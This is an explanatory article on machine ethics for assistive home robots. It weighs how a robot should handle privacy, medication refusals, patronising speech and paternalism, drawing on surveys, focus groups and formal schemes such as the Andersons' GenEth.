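# Machine ethics for assistive robots in the home: which behaviours matter and whether they can be formalised

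## What is an ethical assistive robot?

Assistive robots help people with daily tasks, monitor their safety, connect them with family or keep them company, mostly in the homes of older or disabled people. Machine ethics studies how to make machines themselves behave ethically. Researchers who apply it to assistive robots ask which behaviours such a robot should show and whether they can be formalised. Formalising a behaviour means stating a norm precisely enough that a program can apply it or check whether the robot followed it.

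An invented but ordinary day shows where ethical problems can arise. Nora, an 83-year-old retired chemistry teacher, lives alone with a wheeled robot. At eight it reminds her to take her tablet. She says "yes, yes", but at nine the tablet is still in its tray. Late in the morning her son calls through the robot and steers it down the hall to look for her. He drives it into her bedroom with the camera on while a neighbour is helping her dress. At four the robot says to her, "Let's drink our water now, sweetie."

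The robot did what its makers built it to do. The reminder went off on time, the call connected, and Nora did need a drink. But a considerate human carer would probably have handled all of it differently.

### The home and the robots in it

Engineers use the term "ambient assisted living" for sensors, software and robots built into a home so that a person who needs support can keep living there. Some sensors are worn on the body or in clothing. *Ambient assisted living for frail people through human activity recognition* describes others that are placed on furniture, appliances, walls and doors. A typical system learns what a person usually does and alerts family or a carer in an emergency, or when behaviour changes alarmingly, according to *Unlocking the potential of smartphone and ambient sensors for ADL detection* (ADL stands for activities of daily living, such as washing and eating).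 A robot adds a body that can come into a room, start a conversation or carry something.

*A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2022) sorts elder-care robots into three kinds by the work they do: physical assistance, telepresence and monitoring, and companionship.

Robots for physical assistance take over parts of daily tasks. Obi helps a person eat, and Ramanayake and Nallur judge that it raises few concerns beyond safety. It has to work close to the person's face but needs very little information about their life. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a more recent machine, a plain wheeled robot called Stretch 4, which a University of New Hampshire laboratory runs in the flat of Brian and Brenda Marquis. Several times a day, it asks Brian, who has dementia, whether he wants to exercise, plays him a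 workout video, and prompts him to eat lunch, drink water and take his medicine. Most of this work is prompting, so the robot does less lifting and carrying than its category suggests.

Telepresence robots carry a camera, a microphone and a screen so that someone far away can look around and talk. Ramanayake and Nallur give the humanoid robot Pepper as an example. Digital Journal's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026) describes a newer one, 1.2 metres tall, that works in an Italian hospital. An absent doctor can see patients through it, and it also fetches water and shows people the way to their treatment. Monitoring robots follow a person with a camera and check the video for signs of trouble.

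Companion robots offer conversation, games or something to stroke. New York State's Office for the Aging has given out more than 40,000 robot pets and placed 900 ElliQ devices in homes, CBS News' *AI, robotic companions helping senior New Yorkers feel less lonely* reports. ElliQ is a tabletop machine with a moving, lighted head, a touchscreen and a speaker. According to Origo's *Már a nyugdíjasokat is behálózta a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), it notices when its owner enters the room in the morning, greets her, asks how she slept and remembers what she tells it. Sandra Cota, a 79-year-old user in the Bronx, told the reporter that if she mentions a sore back, the device asks about it later. i24NEWS's *AI companion robot offers new approach to rising global loneliness* reports that its maker, Intuition Robotics, gives it the personality of a "caring granddaughter" and makes it expressive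 in the United States but quieter and more formal in Japan, so Nora's "sweetie" might be acceptable in one country and offensive in the other.

The benefit figures for these devices need careful interpretation. Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026) reports that 95% of the people in a pilot scheme said they were less lonely. CBS News gives the New York agency's figure as a 95% reduction in loneliness and isolation, which is a different and much larger claim. Both figures come from organisations with a stake in the programme, and neither measures how the robot behaved when somebody told it to go away.

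The three kinds overlap in practice. In *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, Respess, Blalock and Lobaton used a Pepper robot for conversation and emotional support in a pilot study with eleven older adults and nine family care partners. ElliQ keeps people company but also reminds them about medicine. A robot's action space, the set of things it can do, matters more ethically than its label. In some dilemmas, a robot that can call a care worker has a way out that an unconnected robot lacks.

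### Machine ethics and the ethics of building and buying

Many ethical questions about assistive robots are for people to answer, such as whether a daughter should buy one in place of visiting, or whether a state should pay for it. *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026) reports on a doctoral student, Clara Xie, who is asking older people what should happen to a companion robot, and to the secrets stored in it, after its owner dies. That decision is for the owner, her heirs and the manufacturer to make, not the robot.

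Builders also have ethical work to do. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapts a safety engineering method in which a group systematically works through a machine's operation to find hazards. In the adapted version, the group looks for ethical hazards, such as a loss of dignity, in a particular assistive robot. This may lead to a better robot, but the group does the ethical thinking.

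Machine ethics concerns the conduct of machines themselves. *AI-Assisted Ethics* (2023), which discusses assistive technology for older people and people with dementia, identifies the central question as whether engineers can and should design more or less autonomous machines to act in morally acceptable ways. Some critics accept that this is possible but still think it would be a mistake.

New York's programme shows how the two kinds of ethics can differ. The agency's director told CBS News that the agency makes sure a company is not collecting personal or medical information before working with it. Yet the device in Sandra Cota's flat remembers her bad back, and Origo adds that users can track their blood pressure with it. The director may have meant something narrow by "collecting", but in either case a rule for choosing suppliers does not settle what the robot should remember or when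 it should bring it up.

### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

A robot can behave well because its designers left it no way to behave badly, or because its software represents an ethical consideration and applies it to the case. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, by the philosopher James Moor, builds a widely used classification around this difference. The lowest kind, ethical impact agents, have good or bad effects whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is one if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design. Moor's examples are the cockpit alarm that warns a pilot when the plane is too close to the ground and the cash machine that must give out the right amount of money. Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information about varied situations and work out a reasonable resolution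 when principles conflict. Full ethical agents do all this and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as adult humans do.

Moor recommends aiming for explicit agents. He thinks we cannot yet build full agents and may never be able to, and that stopping at implicit ones would mean being "content with too little".

An implicit design is sometimes plainly the better choice for a home robot. ElliQ, for example, has a physical button that silences it, so a person who wants quiet doesn't need software to infer her mood. The missed tablet is harder, because no fixed setting suits every case. Always reporting is officious when the tablet is a vitamin, and never reporting is dangerous when missing a dose could kill. To handle both cases, a robot has to consider what the tablet is for, how many doses Nora has missed and what she has said about it, and weigh her well-being (her health,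 safety and comfort) against her autonomy (her control over her own life, including the right to refuse help). Such a robot is a modest example of an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense.

The line between the two is blurry, and Moor (2007) concedes in an earlier version of the argument, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, that the difference may in some cases be only a matter of degree. A reminder robot with one fixed rule is an implicit agent. If its programmers add an exception for vitamins, then one for a resident who has told her doctor she is stopping the drug, at some point the program begins to apply considerations, though nobody could name the line of code where this started. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, objects that Moor's weaker agents are not agents at all. He may be right about the word, but an engineer would still have to decide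 whether the software should represent Nora's refusal as a reason or merely as a button press.

Moor also answers the objection that ethics has no algorithm. He replies that people act ethically without one, so a robot could have a procedure similar to whatever they use, and it need not be perfect to be competent. The reply is fair, but it leaves open how the procedure gets into the robot if the people who use it cannot write it down. Moor thinks robots' lack of common sense is probably the most serious objection, though he hopes they might still do well enough in a limited set of situations. He also cautions that a robot might be competent to decide what a woman should have for her next meal, yet she would still be justified in wanting to decide for herself, a point particularly relevant to home care.

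### Getting norms into the machine

Designers who work top-down encode norms in advance, perhaps from a legal code, a theory of duties or a theory that ranks actions by their consequences. Anyone can then read the rules and see what the robot ought to do. However, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, argue that in a setting as complex as elder care, it can be difficult or even impossible to find general rules for every situation at design time. They cite an estimate that adapting a driverless car's rule book to a single region would take nearly 200 rules.

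Bottom-up methods let the robot learn from examples or from the results of its own actions, so it can pick up local habits that no designer thought of. Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, are the newest candidates for this approach. But bottom-up systems contain no account of what ethical behaviour is, so, as Ramanayake and Nallur point out, nobody can guarantee that what they learn is ethical. For example, a robot that learned to talk from carers who call everyone "sweetie" would do the same.

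Hybrid methods combine fixed rules with learned judgement. Ramanayake and Nallur's simulated robot, which reminds a resident to take medicine, has two fixed rules and a store of past cases, each judged by a practitioner with more than ten years' experience in elder care. Making the rules and the learned judgement support each other is hard, because if learned judgement can override a rule, it can also do so wrongly.

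An ethical governor is a layer of software that checks a robot's candidate actions and permits, forbids or ranks them. It can use written rules, learned judgements or both. In Ramanayake and Nallur's simulation, the robot detects that the resident acknowledged a reminder but did not take her medicine. The governor then compares reporting this to an offsite care worker, logging it and waiting for the next dose, and reminding her again. One of its rules forbids disobeying the resident, and the other requires a report in this situation. If she has just told the robot not to report it, the rules conflict and the governor needs something other than rules to choose a response.

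### Four questions and three tests

In a joint project with Royal Society funding, researchers at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh and University College Dublin asked which kinds of ethical behaviour matter most, whether they can be expressed as algorithms and implemented in a robot, and how to validate a claim that a robot is ethical. Nora's day follows the project's examples, which are privacy, medicine on time, and conversation that is patient without being patronising. According to the project's description, people know intuitively what these require, but it is extremely hard to tell whether a computer can express them.

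Even researchers in the field disagree about the last of those examples. Ramanayake and Nallur put the infantilising of older people under "ethics in the large", along with deception and social isolation, and hold that families and society have to solve such problems because better robots cannot. That seems right about the decision to give a widow a toy dog, but it seems too pessimistic about the word "sweetie", because somebody chose or trained that word and somebody can change it.

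Which behaviours matter most is a question of value. The other three questions can be used to test any proposed norm: can anyone state it exactly, can the robot sense what its terms refer to, and can anyone check that the robot complied? "Do not enter without permission" looks like an easy case and is a good one to test first.

To state it, someone has to say whose permission counts. One reading is that everybody in the room must agree:

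$$\text{enter}(r,t) \rightarrow \forall p\,[\text{in}(p,r,t) \rightarrow \text{permits}(p,t)]$$

In words, if the robot enters room *r* at time *t*, then every person *p* who is in the room at that time permits it. The other obvious reading is that one person's agreement is enough:

$$\text{enter}(r,t) \rightarrow \exists p\,[\text{in}(p,r,t) \land \text{permits}(p,t)]$$

The two rules can give opposite results. If Nora is happy to take her son's call but the neighbour would rather not appear on camera, the "everybody" rule keeps the robot out and the "one person" rule lets it in. If the bedroom is empty, the "everybody" rule lets the robot enter at any time, because nobody is there to object, while the "one person" rule stops it from fetching her glasses. If Nora is lying unconscious on the floor, both rules keep it out.

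A third version would have the robot ask the person whose room it is. This works better in one of Ramanayake and Nallur's scenarios, set in a care home, in which a resident takes a video call while visiting a bedridden patient who does not want to be seen. It works badly in another, in which the resident is in her own room and the visitor is a care worker in the middle of a treatment. It also fails for a married couple who share a bedroom. These problems don't make the norm impossible to state, but they show that the short sentence stood for several different rules, and somebody has to choose among them.

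A robot can use its map to locate a doorway fairly well, but detecting who is behind the door is harder. The robot cannot see in from the hall, and a sensor in the bedroom would also be an intrusion. Permission is hard to detect too. The Marquis' robot asks its question and adds "Please answer yes or no", so that the reply is a clear word a microphone can pick up, but that word may come from the television. Even a "yes" from the user does not establish decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. For a user with dementia, capacity can matter most, and it may differ from one decision to the next.

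A log of where the robot went and which answers it heard is the obvious tool for checking its behaviour. In Ramanayake and Nallur's simulated home, an offsite care worker reviews the record of the robot's interactions several times a week, so an intrusion might come to light a couple of days later. But a log contains what the robot registered, which may differ from what happened. If the software mistook an actor's voice for Nora's, the log will show a permitted entry. Keeping the audio would let a reviewer catch the mistake, but it would also create an archive of recordings from outside Nora's bedroom and require a rule about who may listen to them.

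## Which ethical behaviours matter most?

Even a simple norm such as "do not enter without permission" takes a lot of work to formalise, so designers need to know which norms deserve the effort. Ethicists have listed the risks of using robots in elder care and tried to rank the values at stake. Other researchers have asked older people, carers and the public what they would want a robot to do. Most respondents agree that a robot should take orders from the person it lives with, but they disagree about when it should stop obeying.

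### Lists of concerns and an order of priority

Sharkey and Sharkey (2010), in *Granny and the robots*, name six concerns: loss of human contact; growing feelings of objectification and lost control; loss of privacy; loss of personal liberty; deception and infantilisation (treating an adult like a child); and the question of when an older person should control the robot. They support the first with evidence that includes a study of 2,513 Japanese-American men, in which those whose social life shrank between midlife and old age had a higher risk of dementia. This research concerns human company in general, so it shows what people could lose if robots displaced visitors, but not that they do.

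Sharkey and Sharkey list loss of control as a concern, but they think a robot could also give people more control. They retell a wife's account of finding her husband close to tears in hospital because he had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half and nobody had brought one. The nurse told her not to worry, as staff would have changed the sheets. A robotic wheelchair that took him to the toilet on command could have spared him this, and Sharkey and Sharkey suggest that some frail people might prefer a machine for such intimate tasks. However, they don't rank their concerns, and a program needs a ranking when two of them conflict.

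Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, supply an order. They worked on ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted Care-O-bot, a robot that can fetch things, give reminders and carry video calls, as a home companion for older people. In their framework, the design of such a robot should promote six values:

- autonomy, or setting one's own goals and choosing the means to them
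- independence, or carrying out those goals without other people's permission, help or resources
- enablement, or having access to the means of realising one's goals
- safety, or being able to avoid pain and harm readily
- privacy, or pursuing one's goals unobserved
- social connectedness, or regular contact with friends and loved ones and safe access to strangers one chooses to meet

They put autonomy first because an older person is still an adult. A forgetful or unsteady man of forty keeps the right to decide how he lives, make his own mistakes and see friends his family dislikes. Age alone can't take that right away. Only a reduced ability to run one's own life could, and weak legs or a patchy memory don't reduce that ability. If technology can make up for weakness and isolation, the norms of ordinary adult life should still apply in old age.

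Autonomy also explains part of the value of privacy and company. People need privacy partly so that they can find out, unobserved, what they can still manage. Company is good for people who have chosen it, but a robot that promotes contact for its own sake may just let in people who interfere.

Safety is the other obvious candidate for what matters most. Sorell and Draper accept that a robot should refuse to drop its owner off a balcony, an example they take from the Sharkeys, and that it may sometimes have to report a fall against her wishes. But most risks are much smaller. If a woman would rather risk a week of bruises than stay in her chair or use a walking frame, they think the robot should not interfere and she should be able to switch off its prompts about the frame. They admit that a fall that is minor at 45 may be serious at 90, but they still want a high threshold for intervening,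 because a cautious safety regime could leave her with hardly any autonomy.

Their reason for refusing the balcony request matters to programmers. Even if some suicidal requests are competent, a robot normally cannot tell which. But a robot is no better at judging whether an ordinary refusal is competent, so this argument alone would justify disobedience in every case. It needs another premise, probably that a mistake about the balcony is irreversible, whereas a mistake about the walking frame usually causes only a bruise.

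The framework covers people with decision-making capacity and only moderate physical disability. Sorell and Draper use this restriction to set aside the objection that someone who depends heavily on carers should have less freedom to take risks. The framework does not cover Brian Marquis, who has dementia.

The list of concerns has since grown much longer. For their systematic review, *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025) searched four databases in early 2023, screened 1,518 publications and included 248. They looked for anything that promoted or violated one of five principles (autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, justice and explicability) or brought these principles into conflict. They sorted their findings into opportunities, hazards and unsettled questions, with 60 broad categories, 141 narrower ones and 123 narrower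 still.

Many of the hazards have a matching opportunity. A robot may invade a resident's privacy, but it may also restore some of it by replacing a human helper in the bathroom. It may isolate her or connect her with other people. Leineweber and colleagues therefore think that sweeping judgements about these robots are often misplaced. They did not assess the quality of the publications or weigh the arguments, because they found no accepted method for doing so in ethics, and they warn that much of the debate lacks empirical support. The topics also can't be ranked by how often they come up, because after the first 100 publications the team mostly recorded only new points.

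### What older people told the ACCOMPANY researchers

Draper, Sorell and colleagues held 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK to discuss the values in the framework. The 123 participants were people who might live with such a robot or care for someone who does. Nine groups, with 55 participants, were made up of older people, and the other twelve were made up of informal or professional carers. *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding* reports only the older people's views.

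The groups discussed four invented people. Marie resists the robot's efforts to get her walking. Frank does not want to meet people online. Nina is rude, and the robot tries to improve her manners by expecting her to be polite to it. Louis likes to gamble online and does not want the robot to alert anyone when he falls.

The older participants gave a lot of weight to the wishes of the person at home. One French participant said of elderly people that "if they say no it should be no". The participants assumed that the person had agreed to have the robot, and some pointed out that everyone in the stories was of sound mind. But they did not think a person's wishes should always be followed. They were content for Louis to try to get up by himself, but uncomfortable with a setting that would stop the robot from ever calling for help, even if he could not get up. They did not agree on how bad things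 had to be before the robot should step in. They were also divided over his gambling, with many saying the money was his to enjoy and others wanting some limit so that he could still pay his bills.

Participants were also more willing than Sorell and Draper to let others influence a person's choices. Many thought it acceptable to put some pressure on Frank to try an online fishing forum, and one suggested pretending to press the wrong button so that he would seem to find it by chance. This is paternalism, overriding or bypassing a person's choice for their own good, though Frank could still turn the forum down. Some participants also felt that by accepting a robot meant to help her recover, Marie had agreed to work with it. Draper and colleagues think this can be consistent with autonomy if she understood the terms beforehand. Nobody may force her to walk, but the provider may take back the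 robot, including the features she enjoys.

All the groups tended to favour reminders, including those about medicine. Attempts to change someone's character were less popular. The Dutch groups mostly valued politeness, even to a machine, but some participants elsewhere resisted using the robot to reform Nina. A British participant imagined the robot asking "What's the magic word?" before handing over a cup of tea, and called that infantilising. Draper and colleagues suggest that reminders are more welcome because they help people carry out their own plans.

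These discussions are good evidence that older people care about autonomy, but weaker evidence that it matters most to them. The researchers built the scenarios around the values in their own framework, and the two people who devised the framework also did the initial analysis. No participant used the word "autonomy". The researchers grouped remarks about respecting wishes, having control and not treating someone like a child under that heading, which partly explains why the theme looks so large.

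### How far members of the public agree on rules

Dieter Vanderelst and Jurgen Willems wanted to know whether people could agree on rules specific enough to program. In Robohub's *Survey* (2016), they explained in advance how they would interpret the answers. If most respondents agreed, designers might be able to build the agreed ethical behaviour into a robot. If the answers varied widely, ethical behaviour would seem to be a matter of opinion, and users might have to adjust a robot substantially before using it.

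The researchers used a single case, in which an elderly woman called Annie refuses her medicine. They recruited respondents for the main study through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They kept 223 of the 304 people who finished, excluding those who failed a control question or whose IP address was duplicated or appeared to be outside the United States.

The respondents considered twelve actions the robot could take when Annie refused. Six affected her privacy, such as recording her refusal or informing her doctor, and six affected her autonomy, such as repeating the request or physically restraining her. Respondents first ranked each set by how seriously the actions violated that value. They then marked which actions were permissible if the refusal would lead to a particular illness. The eight illnesses were all non-fatal and had published disability weights from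 0.003 to 0.778, where 0 is full health and 1 is equivalent to death.

To measure agreement on the rankings, Vanderelst and Willems used a statistic called Kendall's *W*:

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Here *m* is the number of respondents and *n* is the number of actions they ranked. Each action's total is the sum of the ranks it received, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. *W* is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and 0 if every action has the same total. It was 0.64 for autonomy and 0.37 for privacy. With 223 respondents, *W* is almost the same as the average correlation between two people's rankings, so two respondents would, on average, agree moderately well about what overrides Annie's choice and only loosely about what invades her privacy.

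Agreement on permissibility was above 75% for about half of the 96 combinations of action and illness. Agreement on a yes-or-no question can't fall below 50%, so this is less impressive than it sounds. People agreed most about extreme cases. They found repeating the request very acceptable and restraint unacceptable whatever the illness. They rejected most restrictions on Annie's autonomy for the four mildest illnesses, and for the three most severe they accepted recording her refusal and telling a doctor or someone she trusted. They disagreed about small intrusions on privacy when the illness was mild, and about how far the robot could restrict her when the illness was severe.

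Vanderelst and Willems drew five rules from the points on which respondents agreed, including one that the robot should always repeat the request. But respondents had said only that the robot *may* ask again, not that it must. Their answers better support a duty to act in the case of acute schizophrenia, where they agreed that doing nothing was unacceptable.

The respondents' median age was 34 and the oldest was 67, so few are likely to have had much experience of Annie's position. Vanderelst and Willems suspect that people disagreed partly because they had to imagine so much of the scenario, and they expect more agreement about a real robot in a known setting. They may be right, but the survey does not confirm this. They checked whether people disagreed about what was permissible only because they disagreed about how invasive each action was, but allowing for this did not increase agreement.

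### What newer studies add

People who have used these robots often want fairly modest things. In *A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots* (2025), older adults liked a sleep mode because it made them feel more in control. Both they and their caregivers disliked that the older adults could not set appointments and reminders themselves. The older adults raised fewer ethical concerns than the caregivers and seemed to find ethical risks hard to identify. Counting complaints is therefore a poor way to rank norms, because people who have never wondered where a robot sends its recordings will not complain about it.

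In *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults*, Tavares de Carvalho, Raimundo and Piçarra (2026) surveyed 235 adults, mostly in the Lisbon area, about the tasks they would accept from a robot. Respondents were more willing to accept help with housekeeping, shopping and managing medicine than with bathing, dressing or using the toilet. On the whole, they did not prefer a machine for intimate care, though Sharkey and Sharkey suggest that some people may. Generation Z reported more fear and discomfort than the older generations, who took a more practical view. The sample was not representative, and people who accept a robot's help with a task may not approve of how the robot does it.

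Evidence about people with dementia is particularly important because Sorell and Draper leave them out. *Independent Living for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, a review, found that participants in several studies disliked continuous monitoring, and that some felt watched even when the robot was inactive. Some also asked whether a robot undermined its user's autonomy when outsiders controlled the device and its data. So control and privacy still matter to people whose capacity is in doubt, or to those who care for them, although someone else may have to help decide what respecting that control and privacy means.

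In *Clinical employment and nursing students' attitudes towards a humanoid social robot*, 475 students gave an average score of 4.0 out of 5 to the statement that older people should be able to choose a robot's functions and disable the rest, but only 1.9 to the statement that older people are able to manage with a robot. Future nurses may therefore find it difficult to leave this choice to older people.

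### Which concerns can design address?

Ramanayake and Nallur leave isolation, infantilisation and deception to families and society, but identify four interpersonal concerns that they think better design can address. Privacy covers who receives a resident's data and whether the robot intrudes on her physically, for instance by filming her in a vulnerable moment. Well-being includes how the robot avoids knocking her over and how it responds to a command that would harm her. Autonomy concerns how much control she should have and whose choice prevails when people disagree. Availability means that the robot has power and a connection when somebody needs it.

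The Sharkeys' six concerns and Sorell and Draper's six values both leave out availability, but engineers need to consider it. Even a robot that never overrides anyone's wishes can't call an ambulance if its battery is flat.

The division works for isolation. If Nora's son visits less often because he can look around her flat through the robot, that is his decision, and changing the robot's software won't make him visit more. Infantilisation is different because a designer would choose to include the "magic word" prompt or the word "sweetie". Draper and colleagues object to a similar strategy in ACCOMPANY. When a user resisted a prompt, the robot or a carer would suggest doing the activity together, as a parent might with a child who refuses to brush her teeth. They argue that a clear refusal from an adult should normally be treated as a refusal. Designers also choose the robot's appearance,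 and Leineweber and colleagues found concerns in the literature that toy-like or child-like robots may infantilise their users. Better wording is harder to find than it looks and won't stop a society from talking down to its older members, but designers can at least leave out the most patronising phrases.

Robot design can also address some questions about deception. The people around a person with dementia decide whether to give her a robot seal that she may take for a real animal, but whether a robot should tell her something false to get a task done is a question about the robot's own conduct. Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, asked lay people and ethics experts about a robot that helps an older adult sort pills. The lay people were cautious about deception when the person was performing badly at this risky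 task, as were the experts under most of the ethical theories they applied, and a programmer could act on that finding.

Conversely, design alone can't settle the interpersonal concerns. Software can stop a video call at a bedroom door, but somebody has to decide which callers it should stop, and Ramanayake and Nallur accept that two care organisations might reasonably decide differently. It seems better to split each concern into an interpersonal part and a design part than to sort whole concerns into those two groups. People have to answer for the decision to bring in a robot and for the settings they choose, and a designer can then ask how the robot should behave within those settings.

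Researchers' labels also vary more than the behaviours they describe. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) classes the right to refuse, pause or mute a device as "decisional privacy". Most other researchers would call this autonomy, but an engineer would build the same off switch under either label.

### A provisional ranking

For a resident who has decision-making capacity, the evidence and arguments suggest roughly this order, with the higher behaviour taking priority when two conflict:

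1. **Get help when she is in serious danger and cannot get it herself.** The older people in the ACCOMPANY groups widely supported this, even against the resident's wishes, and Sorell and Draper's argument allows for it. How serious the danger must be remains unsettled. Keeping the robot charged and connected belongs here as well, but that rests on argument.
2. **Otherwise, accept her refusals.** The focus groups support this, and so does the American survey, at least against restraint in any case and against most other restrictions when the illness is mild. Both leave room for the robot to ask again.
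3. **Keep what the robot learns private unless she agrees to share it.** Survey respondents tolerated more of the intrusions on privacy than of those on autonomy, which gives some support for placing this below refusal. But the two sets of actions were not equally severe, so the support is weak.
4. **Speak to her as an adult and do not deceive her.** There is evidence that people mind about both. Their place below privacy rests on the argument that a patronising sentence usually does less lasting harm than a disclosure, which may be wrong for someone who hears such sentences all day.
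5. **Encourage her to exercise, see people or be more polite.** The focus groups accepted some persuasion, though many participants resisted lessons in manners. The last place rests mainly on the argument that these may be other people's goals for her. A reminder that she set herself is different and belongs much higher, because ignoring it would mean ignoring her own choice.

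## What should a robot do when someone refuses medicine?

At eight, Nora's robot reminds her to take her tablet. At nine she still hasn't taken it, and when the robot asks again she says, "No, I'm not taking it." The robot can accept her answer, remind her again later, or report the refusal to someone such as her son or a nurse. This choice is the medication dilemma. Ranking the prevention of serious danger first and respect for refusals second resolves it only after somebody has decided how dangerous it is to miss the tablet and whether her "no" is a refusal the robot should respect.

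### What the robot would need to know

The danger of refusing a tablet depends on what it is for and how many doses Nora has already missed. The robot can't get this information from a camera image of the tray, so a doctor or pharmacist has to supply it.

In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson imagine a robot called ETHEL that works in an assisted living facility. It tells a resident, who is in the middle of a conversation, that it is time for a medicine meant to make him more comfortable. He says he will take it later, and the robot accepts this. By the second reminder, a doctor has indicated that the resident will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine. He ignores the robot, so it explains the problem, and when he still does not respond it goes to find a nurse. His behaviour has hardly changed between the two reminders, but waiting would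 now do him more harm.

Refusing medicine is different from forgetting it or saying "later". A second reminder helps someone who forgot a tablet do what she already meant to do, but repeatedly reminding someone who has decided not to take it is nagging. Dunn, in *A person-centred approach to providing care at home*, discusses the case of Mdm Kwok, an independent older woman in Singapore who forgets her prescribed medicine but can say clearly what she values. A carer can learn very little about what she wants from her missed doses. A robot would see the same full tray whether she had forgotten or refused, so it would have to ask her, and some people who refused will say they forgot because they don't want an argument.

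A refusal may also rest on a mistake. Nora might stop taking a tablet because it makes her dizzy, without knowing that stopping suddenly is dangerous. The robot can partly address this by telling her about the danger and asking again, which is a good reason to allow at least one repeat request. Her decision-making capacity is harder to judge, since the robot can infer almost nothing about it from one spoken "no".

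Reporting can also lead someone to hide refusals. If Nora learns that the robot tells her son about every refusal, she can drop the tablet into a plant pot, and the robot will record that she took it. Her son would then know less than he did before the robot started reporting. She might feel differently about reports to a nurse she chose, or reports that cover only one drug, so "report it" covers several different actions.

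### Should a robot ever overrule a competent person?

In *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, Liedo (2024) argues that a robot for competent older people should never act paternalistically on its own. Her example is ROB-IN, a publicly funded Spanish project to build a robot for people who live at home and do not depend on others for care. She accepts that such a robot should remind them about medicine, but holds that it must always put their autonomy before their well-being.

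Liedo starts by presuming that these users have capacity and, like Sorell and Draper, does not think that old age or an unwise choice removes it. She says this type of robot is no longer suitable for a user who loses capacity.

Liedo also thinks that a robot lacks the standing to overrule anyone. A relative who tries to stop a woman from salting her food may be acting legitimately. A robot might know the medical facts better than the relative, but it has no relationship with her that could justify interfering. Liedo takes this point from Ho's *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*. Ho argues that people expect goodwill from one another, which gives them some reason to step in when someone is in trouble, and that a robot with no feelings or will lacks this reason. In Ho's example, a seriously ill man has decided to die. If a passer-by stops him, he can properly resent them. If a robot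 stops him, resenting it would be pointless, and Ho finds this more awful.

Her two remaining reasons are more practical. The user still has a family and a clinic, so nobody needs to delegate the hardest conflicts to a machine. Running one's own life is also part of living well, so a robot that overrides users for the sake of their well-being also reduces it.

Ho's argument does not fully support Liedo's conclusion. Ho concludes that, other things being equal, a human has more reason than a robot to intervene, but accepts that other reasons can outweigh this difference, for instance when the robot is much better able to do the job. Other things are not equal in Nora's kitchen at nine in the morning, because only the robot is there. Ho also accepts that a robot can act as a surrogate for the people who deploy it, so if Nora's doctor sets it to report missed heart tablets, any paternalism comes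 from the doctor.

The strongest objection is to Liedo's presumption that the person refusing has capacity. Capacity can be lost within hours, and missed medicine may be the cause. A woman with diabetes whose blood sugar is dangerously high or low can become confused and refuse treatment she would have accepted that morning. Liedo's answer, that she should no longer have this kind of robot, helps only after somebody has noticed the change, and if she lives alone there may be only the robot to detect it. A robot that treats every refusal as competent would respect considered refusals, but it would also leave her without help while she is confused.

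This reply justifies telling someone about the refusal, but not hiding the tablet in yoghurt or nagging her every ten minutes, since neither would help anyone find out whether she is confused. Liedo's own position permits a report, because she allows a robot to take part in an intervention that humans supervise and take responsibility for. The remaining disagreement is about when the robot should report a refusal to those humans, and it is narrow enough for someone to try to write down an answer.

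### How the Andersons score a refusal

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, start from the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, which binds unless a weightier duty overrides it in the case at hand. A theory with a single supreme rule, such as "maximise happiness", runs into exceptions, whereas a list of duties can include both preventing harm and respecting autonomy. The drawback is that Ross's followers have no general procedure for deciding which duty takes priority, and hold that the answer is intuitively obvious in particular cases.

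The Andersons' method collects such obvious cases and uses a program, GenEth, to work out a general principle from them (Anderson and Anderson, 2014). An ethicist enters a case with two possible actions, names the features that matter ethically and says which action is right. Each feature creates a duty to increase or reduce it. The ethicist then scores each action on each duty with a whole number, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it.

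In their worked example, someone refuses medicine and the robot can notify an overseer or not. There are two duties, to minimise harm and to respect autonomy, in that order. Not notifying allows some harm but respects her choice, so it scores (−1, 1). Notifying prevents the harm but goes against her choice, so it scores (1, −1). The ethicist judges that preventing harm matters more in this case, which makes notifying the right action. GenEth subtracts the scores of the wrong action from those of the right one:

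$$(1,-1)-(-1,1)=(2,-2)$$

Notifying scores two points better on harm and two points worse on autonomy. The program stores this difference, (2, −2), as a positive example, meaning that the first action is preferable, and stores the reverse, (−2, 2), as a negative example.

GenEth then learns from these examples by inductive logic programming, which finds a logical rule that covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. It starts with a rule that accepts everything, because the minimum for each duty is set as low as the scale allows. Here the minimums are (−2, −2), so both examples pass. If the program raises the minimum for harm to −1, (2, −2) still passes and (−2, 2) fails, so it can stop. After this one case, the rule is that an action may be preferred to another unless it scores two points worse on harm.

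That rule is crude, and later cases will contradict it. When no single set of minimums can separate the right answers from the wrong ones, GenEth adds an alternative set, so the principle becomes a list of clauses joined by "or". If the ethicist has given opposite answers to two cases with identical scores, the program flags the contradiction, and the ethicist has to find a missing duty or a scale with too few values. For example, if a nurse should be told about one refusal but not another, and both score (2, −2), the scores leave out a relevant difference between the two medicines.

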